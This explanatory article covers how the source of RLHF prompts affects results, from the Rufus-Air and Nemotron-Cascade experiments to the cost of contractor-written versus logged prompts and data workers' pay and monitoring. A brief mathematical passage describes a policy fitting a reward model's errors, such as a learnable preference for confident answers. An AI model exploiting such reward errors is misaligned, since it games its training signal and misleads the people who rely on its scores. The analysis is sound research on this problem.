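*Rufus-Air*, from a team at Amazon, describes using RLHF as the last of many training stages. The model could already reason, write code and use tools, and this stage was meant to make its open-ended answers more concise, helpful and harmless. The team used a publicly available reward model with eight billion parameters and considered three preference datasets as sources of prompts. Before training, the team removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers and scored the rest.

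| Dataset | Original examples | After filtering | Average length of chosen answer (tokens) | Average score gap, chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 1,055 | 5.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 439 | 6.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | 79 | 4.2 |

HelpSteer3 looked promising because the reward model separated its good answers from its bad ones most clearly. But during training, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score answers to such varied and complex requests. Telling apart two answers that somebody else wrote is evidently easier than scoring the many similar answers that one model produces during training.

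Training on Anthropic's unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts also noticeably damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The team then used only the 75,815 prompts that had passed the filter, which helped, though it is unclear why. The filter removed prompts based on their old answers, which the reinforcement learning never used, so the discarded prompts themselves must have been flawed. Perhaps conversations with an empty reply were often damaged in other ways.

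With the filtered prompts, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.06 to 89.05 on hard prompts and from 38.56 to 52.97 on creative writing. The other scores the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing score was still below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, another company's model built on the same base.

These results don't show that HH-RLHF has the best prompts of the three. The team reports no Arena-Hard scores for models trained on the other sets, and its choice depended on what one fairly small reward model could score. A stronger reward model might have made HelpSteer3 the better option. The team also doesn't say why it didn't choose Arena. Arena-Hard comes from the same website, so using Arena would have made the test results harder to interpret, but there is no sign that this influenced the decision. The team also added a penalty to the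 reward for overlong answers, which may explain part of the gain.

The result is still surprising because crowdworkers wrote these short messages in conversations with a much weaker model, and several years later the messages helped a capable model handle difficult requests from a different group of people. Training prompts evidently don't have to resemble the requests a model will face, as long as the reward model can identify the better answer.

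A simplified calculation shows why unfamiliar prompts cause problems. Treat each reward score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose that across the reference model's answers to one prompt, quality and error each follow a bell curve, with variances $s_q^2$ and $s_e^2$, and are unrelated to each other. Training to the optimum of the RLHF objective then raises the average score by

$$\frac{s_q^2}{\beta} + \frac{s_e^2}{\beta}$$

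The first term is real improvement and the second is error. On a familiar kind of prompt, the errors might be half as spread out as the differences in quality. Then $s_e^2$ is a quarter of $s_q^2$, and 80% of the rise in score is real. If the errors are twice as spread out as the differences in quality, only 20% is real.

The KL divergence from the reference model is $(s_q^2 + s_e^2)/(2\beta^2)$, so it splits in the same proportions. With the larger errors, 80% of the policy's movement away from the reference model comes from fitting the reward model's mistakes. This movement can also disturb skills unrelated to the prompt.

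Some real errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident answers, that a policy can learn quickly and apply to every prompt. Others vary from prompt to prompt and are hard to learn, which may be why the reward rose so slowly with HelpSteer3.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* team also found that unfamiliar prompts made RLHF training unstable, and solved the problem by taking its prompts from the reward model's training data. That dataset contained 82,000 preference pairs, including HelpSteer2 and most of HelpSteer3, and the reward model had 72 billion parameters. The team had removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective pulled the policy back when training became unstable.

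Prompts from HelpSteer3 made the *Rufus-Air* model worse but were part of a successful recipe at NVIDIA. NVIDIA's reward model was nine times as large and had been trained on human judgements of answers to those prompts. The team reports that larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better, while smaller ones are more influenced by style. The two projects also trained different models, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference, but the contrast is a good reason to name the reward model when ranking prompt sets.

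*Nemotron-Cascade* leaves maths and competitive programming prompts out of RLHF. Including maths prompts had lowered the model's AIME 2025 score by 2 percentage points, only about 0.6 of a problem on a 30-problem test. RLHF without these prompts still improved the model's maths and programming. It made the model less wordy and repetitive, which helped it finish its reasoning within the length limit.

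RLHF lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of strict instructions such as a required format or length. The team attributes the drop to overlap between its RLHF prompts and the test's prompts, because on similar requests the reward model had encouraged answers that people like, while the test measures only whether the model followed the instructions. A later training stage, in which a program checked the answers, reversed the drop. The order of stages therefore affects how careful a developer has to be with RLHF prompts. NVIDIA ran RLHF first, but Amazon ran it last, so no later stage could undo any harm.

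The match between prompts and reward model also mattered in earlier work. Targeted prompts can be very effective, but only if the reward model can assess answers in that subject. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried to improve Tülu 2's results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by training it on 20,000 prompts from different sources. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to as much as 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts.

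### Broad and narrow prompt sets

Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards, the extreme case of a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones. Training on 100 maths prompts mainly damaged the model's maths performance, while training on 10,000 mixed prompts damaged performance on everything they tested.

They also ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already strong at maths, and got a different result. With 100 maths problems, random rewards improved its accuracy on two sets of competition problems, MATH and AMC. With 10,000 WildChat prompts, accuracy barely improved on MATH and fell on AMC.

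Clay and colleagues attribute this to the answers the model already tends to give. Because the model produces these answers most often, they receive the most accidental rewards. Training repeatedly on the same few problems makes the model more certain of these answers, which helps when they are right. With a broad set of prompts, the rewards reinforce many different answers to many different prompts, and the model becomes less certain about everything.

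Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, stayed low or fell slightly with the narrow prompt sets and rose with the broad ones. In OLMo 3, the rise came later if the model had already been through SFT, and later still after DPO.

The explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo. OLMo 3 already answered most school maths problems correctly, so becoming more certain of its usual answers should have helped it too, but its accuracy fell sharply.

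Training on 10,000 maths prompts and on 100 mixed prompts would help separate the effect of breadth from the effect of repetition. Developers would never use random rewards on purpose, so the findings are most relevant to prompts for which the reward model is little better than chance.

A broader mix of prompts does far less harm when the rewards are informative. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their model on chat prompts with a reward model, on maths prompts with a program that checked the answers, or on both in equal parts.

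| Training prompts | Maths (MATH-500) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT only) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and maths | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Maths only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Training on maths prompts alone did not improve chat, and training on chat prompts alone improved maths only a little. Training on a mixture kept 88% of the gain both in maths and on WildBench, but only 41% of the gain on AlpacaEval. All three runs had 120 training steps, so the mixed run had only about half as many on each subject. Some of the loss on AlpacaEval may be due to less training on chat, and a longer run might have recovered it.

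### What Arena data adds

Prompts can also improve a test score because they come from the same people as the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena's rankings, tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command models on three mixtures of the same size, with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The rest of each mixture came from a private collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding examples. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts.

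| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30% of Arena data brought nearly three quarters of the improvement. Because the training was supervised, the model learned to imitate the answers in the Arena examples, so some of the gain could come from the answers' style rather than the prompts.

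Because general knowledge didn't improve, the researchers conclude that the gains were highly specific to Arena. Arena's prompts give good reason to suspect this. Of the prompts that the team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so the training data could have contained near-copies of some test requests. Arena's users also have particular interests. An early release of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

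A flat MMLU score is weak evidence that tuning failed to make a model more helpful to users in general. MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and learning to answer people well rarely changes how many facts a model knows. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, none of the 14 preference datasets changed the factual score by more than about a point, even when instruction following improved by more than eight points.

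A better test would use requests from people who had never visited Arena. Other experiments suggest that some of the benefit would carry over to them. Training on WildChat prompts raised scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v2 in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, and training on Anthropic's crowdworker prompts raised the *Rufus-Air* model's score on Arena-Hard v2. The Arena gain probably reflected both general skill and fit to one audience, in unknown proportions. That distinction matters a great deal to a hospital choosing a chatbot, but hardly at all to a company that wants a high place on Arena's leaderboard.

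Arena's votes are riskier to train on than its prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained Tülu 2 on Arena votes with DPO. Instruction following improved from 44.2 to about 51, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with 2023 votes and to 58.1 with 2024 votes. The paper suggests that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Scoring new answers with a different judge should avoid that bias, although the prompts may also have contributed to the fall in safety.

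### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

A direct test of the prompt source would change only who wrote the prompts and keep the model, the judge and the number of prompts the same. No published RLHF experiment seems to have compared contractors with ordinary users in this way. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it compares prompts written by users with prompts written by language models, and it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF.

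The researchers took users' opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, and had a newer model answer the rest. They compared these prompts with ones from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write the request. In two comparisons, the same model answered both sets of prompts, and both sets had the same number of examples. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested it on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn tasks that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

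| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Users' prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

The models tuned on users' prompts scored higher both times, by 0.59 and 0.68 points. Ma and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the prompts, but they also had more users' prompts to choose from. They kept the 11% whose answers a language model had rated highest in the first comparison, and the best 44% in the second. The Magpie prompts had been through a similar filter, but it may have been less strict. The team that collected LMSYS-Chat-1M also created MT-Bench, so the test may reflect these users' interests more than other people's.

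The answers affected the score much more than who wrote the prompts. The same model scored 4.15 when the team trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M with the best original answer to each prompt. It scored 6.82 when trained on the full set of users' prompts with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B. That gain of 2.67 points is about four times the gain from using prompts written by people instead of by a model.

The users' prompts didn't lead to higher scores with every model. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.85 when tuned on another Magpie set and 6.49 when tuned on the users' prompts. That Magpie set contained two-turn conversations, while Ma and colleagues had kept only opening messages. The model tuned on the users' prompts scored higher on the first turn of the test and lower on the second, so the structure of the prompts may have mattered more than who wrote them.

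Contractors and users would also be hard to compare because they differ in what they ask about, how much they write, how clearly they write and how many people contribute. The number of people matters in itself. In RLHI, data from ten heavy users trained a worse model than the same amount from many users. An experiment that didn't control for these differences would measure their combined effect. That would help a developer decide which source to buy or collect, but it wouldn't show whether people with a real need write better training prompts than people who are paid to imagine one.

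Researchers could isolate the effect of the prompts' source by matching them by subject, length and number of writers before training. For example, they could pair a contractor's request for help with a broken boiler with one from somebody whose boiler had actually broken. The same model would answer both, the same reward model would score the answers, and the test would use requests from a third group of people. However, a reward model trained mostly on answers to contractors' prompts would probably score such answers more accurately, and that alone could make contractors' prompts produce the better tuned model. Repeating the experiment with a second reward model, trained on answers to users' prompts, would show how much of the result depended on the reward model.

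## What does a usable prompt cost?

No experiment has settled whether contractors or users write better training prompts, so developers often choose a source by price. Prices are hard to compare because a quote for "a prompt" may also cover an ideal answer, a ranking of several answers or a rubric. It helps to work out the cost of the prompt alone first, since a prompt from a cheap source needs as much judging as one from an expensive one.

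### Writing, mining and borrowing

For a contractor-written prompt, the developer pays for the writing, the checking and the prompts that fail the check:

$$\frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours} \times (1 + \text{review share})}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

The review share is the cost of checking a prompt as a fraction of the cost of writing it. Suppose a specialist earns $100 an hour and takes an hour and a half to write a prompt, the review share is 20%, and 70% of prompts pass. Each prompt costs $180 to write and review, and dividing by 0.7 gives about $257 per usable prompt. All four figures are assumptions, but if only the hourly rate changes, a usable prompt still costs about 2.6 times that rate.

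The formula leaves out the vendor's margin and fixed costs. If recruiting the specialists and writing the brief costs $10,000, that adds $50 to each prompt in an order of 200, but $1 in an order of 10,000.

Short chat messages are far cheaper. Surge AI's work platform paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*, a late 2025 feature in The Verge. At that rate, a message that takes five minutes to write costs $4.29, assuming the same review and acceptance rate. Meta seems to have paid a similar amount per comparison for *Llama 2*. *Multilingual Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, cites an estimate that the preference data cost about $8 million. Spread over 1.4 million comparisons, that is $5.70 each, which covers both writing the prompt and choosing between two answers.

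For a logged query, the developer pays to process every raw prompt but keeps only some of them:

$$\frac{\text{cost of processing one raw prompt}}{\text{share kept}}$$

The RIP filter kept 22.7% of WildChat prompts. At that rate, if processing each prompt costs one cent, a usable prompt costs about 4 cents. One cent is a plausible price for this filter, which needs 64 answers to every prompt. If each answer is 500 tokens long, one cent pays for all 64 at about 31 cents per million tokens.

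Those 4 cents don't include the cost of labels, running a product or meeting privacy duties. A company with a popular chatbot would pay to run it anyway, but WildChat ran its chatbot to collect the data and had to pay for the answers. If each answer had cost 2 cents, a usable prompt would have cost 13 cents.

A repurposed set has a third kind of bill, because someone has to find the dataset, read its licence and convert its format:

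$$\frac{\text{price and staff time} + \text{number of prompts} \times \text{processing cost}}{\text{number kept}}$$

*Rufus-Air* kept 75,815 of the 112,052 examples in HH-RLHF. Assuming $3,000 of staff time and a cent per example, each prompt kept cost about 5 cents. Strict filtering can make free data expensive. *Rufus-Air* also kept only about 2,200 of 36,614 web-search questions. If testing cost an average of $1 per question, each question kept would have cost about $17.

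Repurposed prompts are also cheap because the developer rarely pays the people who wrote them. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, argue that paying the people who wrote the training text should be the largest cost of producing a language model. Prompts are a tiny part of that text, but the argument clearly applies to a forum user whose question ends up in a preference dataset. The 5 cents in the calculation above includes no payment to that user.

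### What judging adds

A rubric can cost several times as much as its prompt. *Feeding the machine* reports that people often spend ten hours or more on a single rubric, which may contain over a dozen criteria. At $100 an hour, and with the same assumptions about review and acceptance as before, a prompt and its rubric together cost about $1,970.

A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000, according to several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed at AI developers and at start-ups that sell these tasks. The interviews were published in early 2026 in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader, such as a rubric or a program that tests the result. Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the 200 tasks in APEX, its benchmark of professional work, or over $2,500 each, though a public test may get more checking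 than training data does.

Some tasks also need a simulated website or office program, which adds to their cost. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good replica of a product like Slack at about $300,000. If a developer writes 300 tasks for the Slack replica, the replica adds about $1,000 to the cost of each.

Choosing between two answers is much cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a human comparison cost $0.67 in 2023, based on Google Cloud's price of 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. A comparison by GPT-4 cost about 6 cents. Lambert's textbook puts 2026 prices at $1 or more for a human comparison, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent for one by a model.

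### Spreading the cost of one prompt

A developer can get many comparisons from one prompt by having people rank several answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose a specialist on $100 an hour needs five minutes per answer to read and rank them. The cost of each pair, including its share of the prompt, is then:

| Source of the prompt | Ranking 4 answers (6 pairs) | Ranking 9 answers (36 pairs) |
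|---|---|---|
| Written by a specialist, $257 | $48.41 | $9.23 |
| Taken from a log, 4 cents | $5.56 | $2.08 |

Long rankings help most when the prompt is expensive, but they make the data look larger than it is because the pairs depend on each other. If a labeler puts answer A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing new. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but picking one of the 362,880 possible orders takes only about 18.5 yes-or-no choices. The 36 pairs therefore contain at most about half as much information as 36 separate comparisons would. They also all concern a single request, so they don't widen the range of requests the data covers.

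In reinforcement learning, the policy can answer the same prompt hundreds of times without new human labels. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a start-up that sells training tasks, assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times in each of five training runs, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million. That comes to 320 attempts and $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay well for tasks, since a bad one wastes that computing.

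The company would profit if developers accepted the argument, but it is reasonable for long tasks. It is much weaker for ordinary chat. With answers of 500 tokens, the same 320 attempts cost $2.40 in computing. A $257 prompt costs about 100 times as much, so a developer has little reason to buy an expensive chat prompt just to protect the computing budget.

Vendors can also sell the same prompt to several customers. Two of the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, presumably because vendors expect to sell a shared task to several developers. The drawback of a shared licence is that rival developers can train their models on the same prompts.

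### What the work pays

Advertised pay for the same kind of work varies enormously. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the platforms' public job boards. In early December 2026, the medians on the highest-paying and lowest-paying platforms were as follows:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
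| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the pay gap between platforms exists because they hire in different countries. The gap is still large among jobs open to US residents, where the best-paying platform typically offers 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The median rate for these jobs is $90 an hour in red-teaming, and the same in maths and science. The listings mix prompt writing with rating and other work, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours a worker will get.

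By this formula, a legal prompt that takes an hour and a half would cost $363 at the highest median rate and $51 at the lowest. If the cheaper writer needs twice as long and only half as many prompts pass, the lower cost rises to $206.

Individual offers can be higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters offered up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes an earlier Bloomberg story, says Surge AI has offered as much as $1,000 an hour for start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. These are maximum rates for rare skills, so they are a poor basis for a budget.

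The same summary reports that Mercor pays its professionals more than $1.5 million a day. The company pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Dividing one figure by the other gives about $350 per person per week. At $81 an hour, the average rate Mercor advertised in September 2025, that is a little over four hours of work. The two figures are a few months apart, and some people work far more than this, but many of the 30,000 must be working very little.

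Low-paid data work continues alongside the expert jobs. In an essay discussed in a 2025 TIME newsletter, Mechanize argued that highly skilled specialists would replace low-skilled contractors. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told TIME that she saw no decline in the traditional workforce. The same people who used to label data or moderate content now check the behaviour of AI models.

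### Cancelled projects and monitored screens

Workers complain most often that projects stop without warning and that pay falls when they restart. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended Musen, a large project for Meta, and told thousands of contractors that the project's scope had changed. Some had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. According to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, more than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, and Mercor offered them a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than Musen had paid. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details were wrong.

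Musen's workers tagged videos, but people who write prompts and rubrics describe the same pattern. Katya, the former content marketer in Dzieza's feature, lost her first Mercor project within days of joining. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to write prompts that made the model fail. Mercor told Dzieza that the work is project-based contracting that can pause or end as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

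The interruptions come partly from how developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch from chemists, and stops the project while it trains the model on the result. It may then want data only from organic chemists, or no more data at all. The head of Invisible, another vendor, told Fast Company Middle East that a client may want 50 computational biologists overnight and usable data within a week. Vendors therefore keep more people available than they have work for. These people are independent contractors and aren't paid while they wait, so the price of a prompt doesn't include their idle time.

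Workers also object to monitoring. Mercor requires many of them to install Insightful, a program that tracks their computer activity and can flag time as unproductive, which may reduce their pay. One screenwriter complained that she could not charge for going to the toilet or stretching a sore back. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. A television producer who feared losing his place switched the software off while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid when he exceeded the time limit. Records from such software can understate how long a prompt takes, and a manager who uses them to set the next time limit will set it too low.

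Tighter time limits don't always save money. The retail specialist's limit was cut from eight hours per task to three and a half. If 70% of tasks passed before a cut like that, it stops saving money once the acceptance rate falls below 31%. Better models also raise the cost of each prompt. One linguist went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one by late 2025, because the model could now answer almost anything he asked. At the same weekly pay, each of his prompts cost three or four times as much.

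In three class actions filed within six months, workers accuse Mercor of controlling them so closely that it should treat them as employees. Workers have brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI. If the workers win, overtime and other benefits would raise the price of contractor-written prompts but have little effect on the price of logged ones.

### How much do developers spend?

Developers don't publish what they spend on prompts, and the available totals combine prompts with answers, ratings, rubrics and simulated software. *Feeding the machine* puts spending on all training data in 2025 at over $10 billion, mostly by about five companies, based on a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders.

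That estimate may be high. Scale AI expected revenue of about $2 billion in 2025, some of it from software and government work. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor was earning at a rate of $500 million a year, and Handshake's AI business at $150 million. These add up to less than $4 billion. The rest of the estimate would have to come from smaller vendors, the developers' own staff and growth at Surge since 2024.

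Sources also disagree about whether human data costs more than computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the large data vendors' 2024 revenue with the computing cost of that year's leading models and found that the data cost about 3.1 times as much. But they counted only each model's final training run, leaving out experiments and the cost of building data centres. Barber and Denain looked at all research computing and reached the opposite conclusion. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

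The gap has probably widened since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing during the year. These totals include serving users as well as training. Even so, Anthropic's spending in that quarter was about as large as the estimate for the whole industry's spending on training data in 2025.

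The source of the prompts can determine how much a small project pays for them. Zhu and Kang discuss MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that needed about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. If a human-labelled example costs $100, as they assume, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. The same number of prompts from public datasets, at 5 cents each and with the answers checked by a program, would have cost $7,000.

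### What $100,000 buys

Suppose again that one request in 10,000 comes from somebody on dialysis who wants to fast safely during Ramadan. A developer with $100,000 can pay kidney specialists $257 per usable prompt and get about 389. It could also search a log, where the cost of a prompt depends on how common the request is:

$$\frac{\text{cost of processing one raw prompt}}{\text{frequency of the request} \times \text{share kept}}$$

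At a cent per message and 22.7% kept, each usable prompt costs about $441, so commissioning prompts is cheaper. But the developer can run the full process only on messages flagged by a simple classifier. The classifier might cost a hundredth of a cent per message, catch every real request and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, leaving about 100 false alarms for each real request. Filtering the flagged messages for quality costs a cent each and keeps 22.7%, as before. The developer then has to separate the real requests from the false alarms. A model might do this at no extra cost, or a specialist might need a minute per message at $100 an hour.

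| Method | Cost per usable prompt | Prompts for $100,000 | Cheaper than writing if the request is more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists write the prompts | $257 | 389 | |
| Full processing of every message | $441 | 227 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Classifier, then a specialist's check | $177 | 564 | 1 in 14,600 |
| Classifier, then a model's check | $9 | 11,300 | 1 in 290,000 |

All of these costs are assumptions, but the last two rows differ only in whether a specialist or a model rejects the false alarms. Halving the number of false alarms would nearly halve the cost if a specialist rejects them, but would lower it by only about a quarter if a model does. A developer should therefore test whether a model can reliably recognize the request before deciding that the request is too rare to look for.

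The log also has to be large enough, and for most developers its size is a much tighter limit than the budget. WildChat's million or so conversations would contain about 105 requests of this kind, of which the filter would keep 24. Collecting the 11,300 prompts in the last row would require about 500 million messages. ChatGPT's users sent that many in under five hours in June 2025, but a hospital's booking assistant might never receive that many.

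The saving also depends on how the developer scores the answers. If each prompt needs a ten-hour rubric, taking the prompt from the log cuts the total cost by only 13%, from about $1,970 to $1,720. If an existing reward model can score the answers, the developer saves nearly the whole $257.
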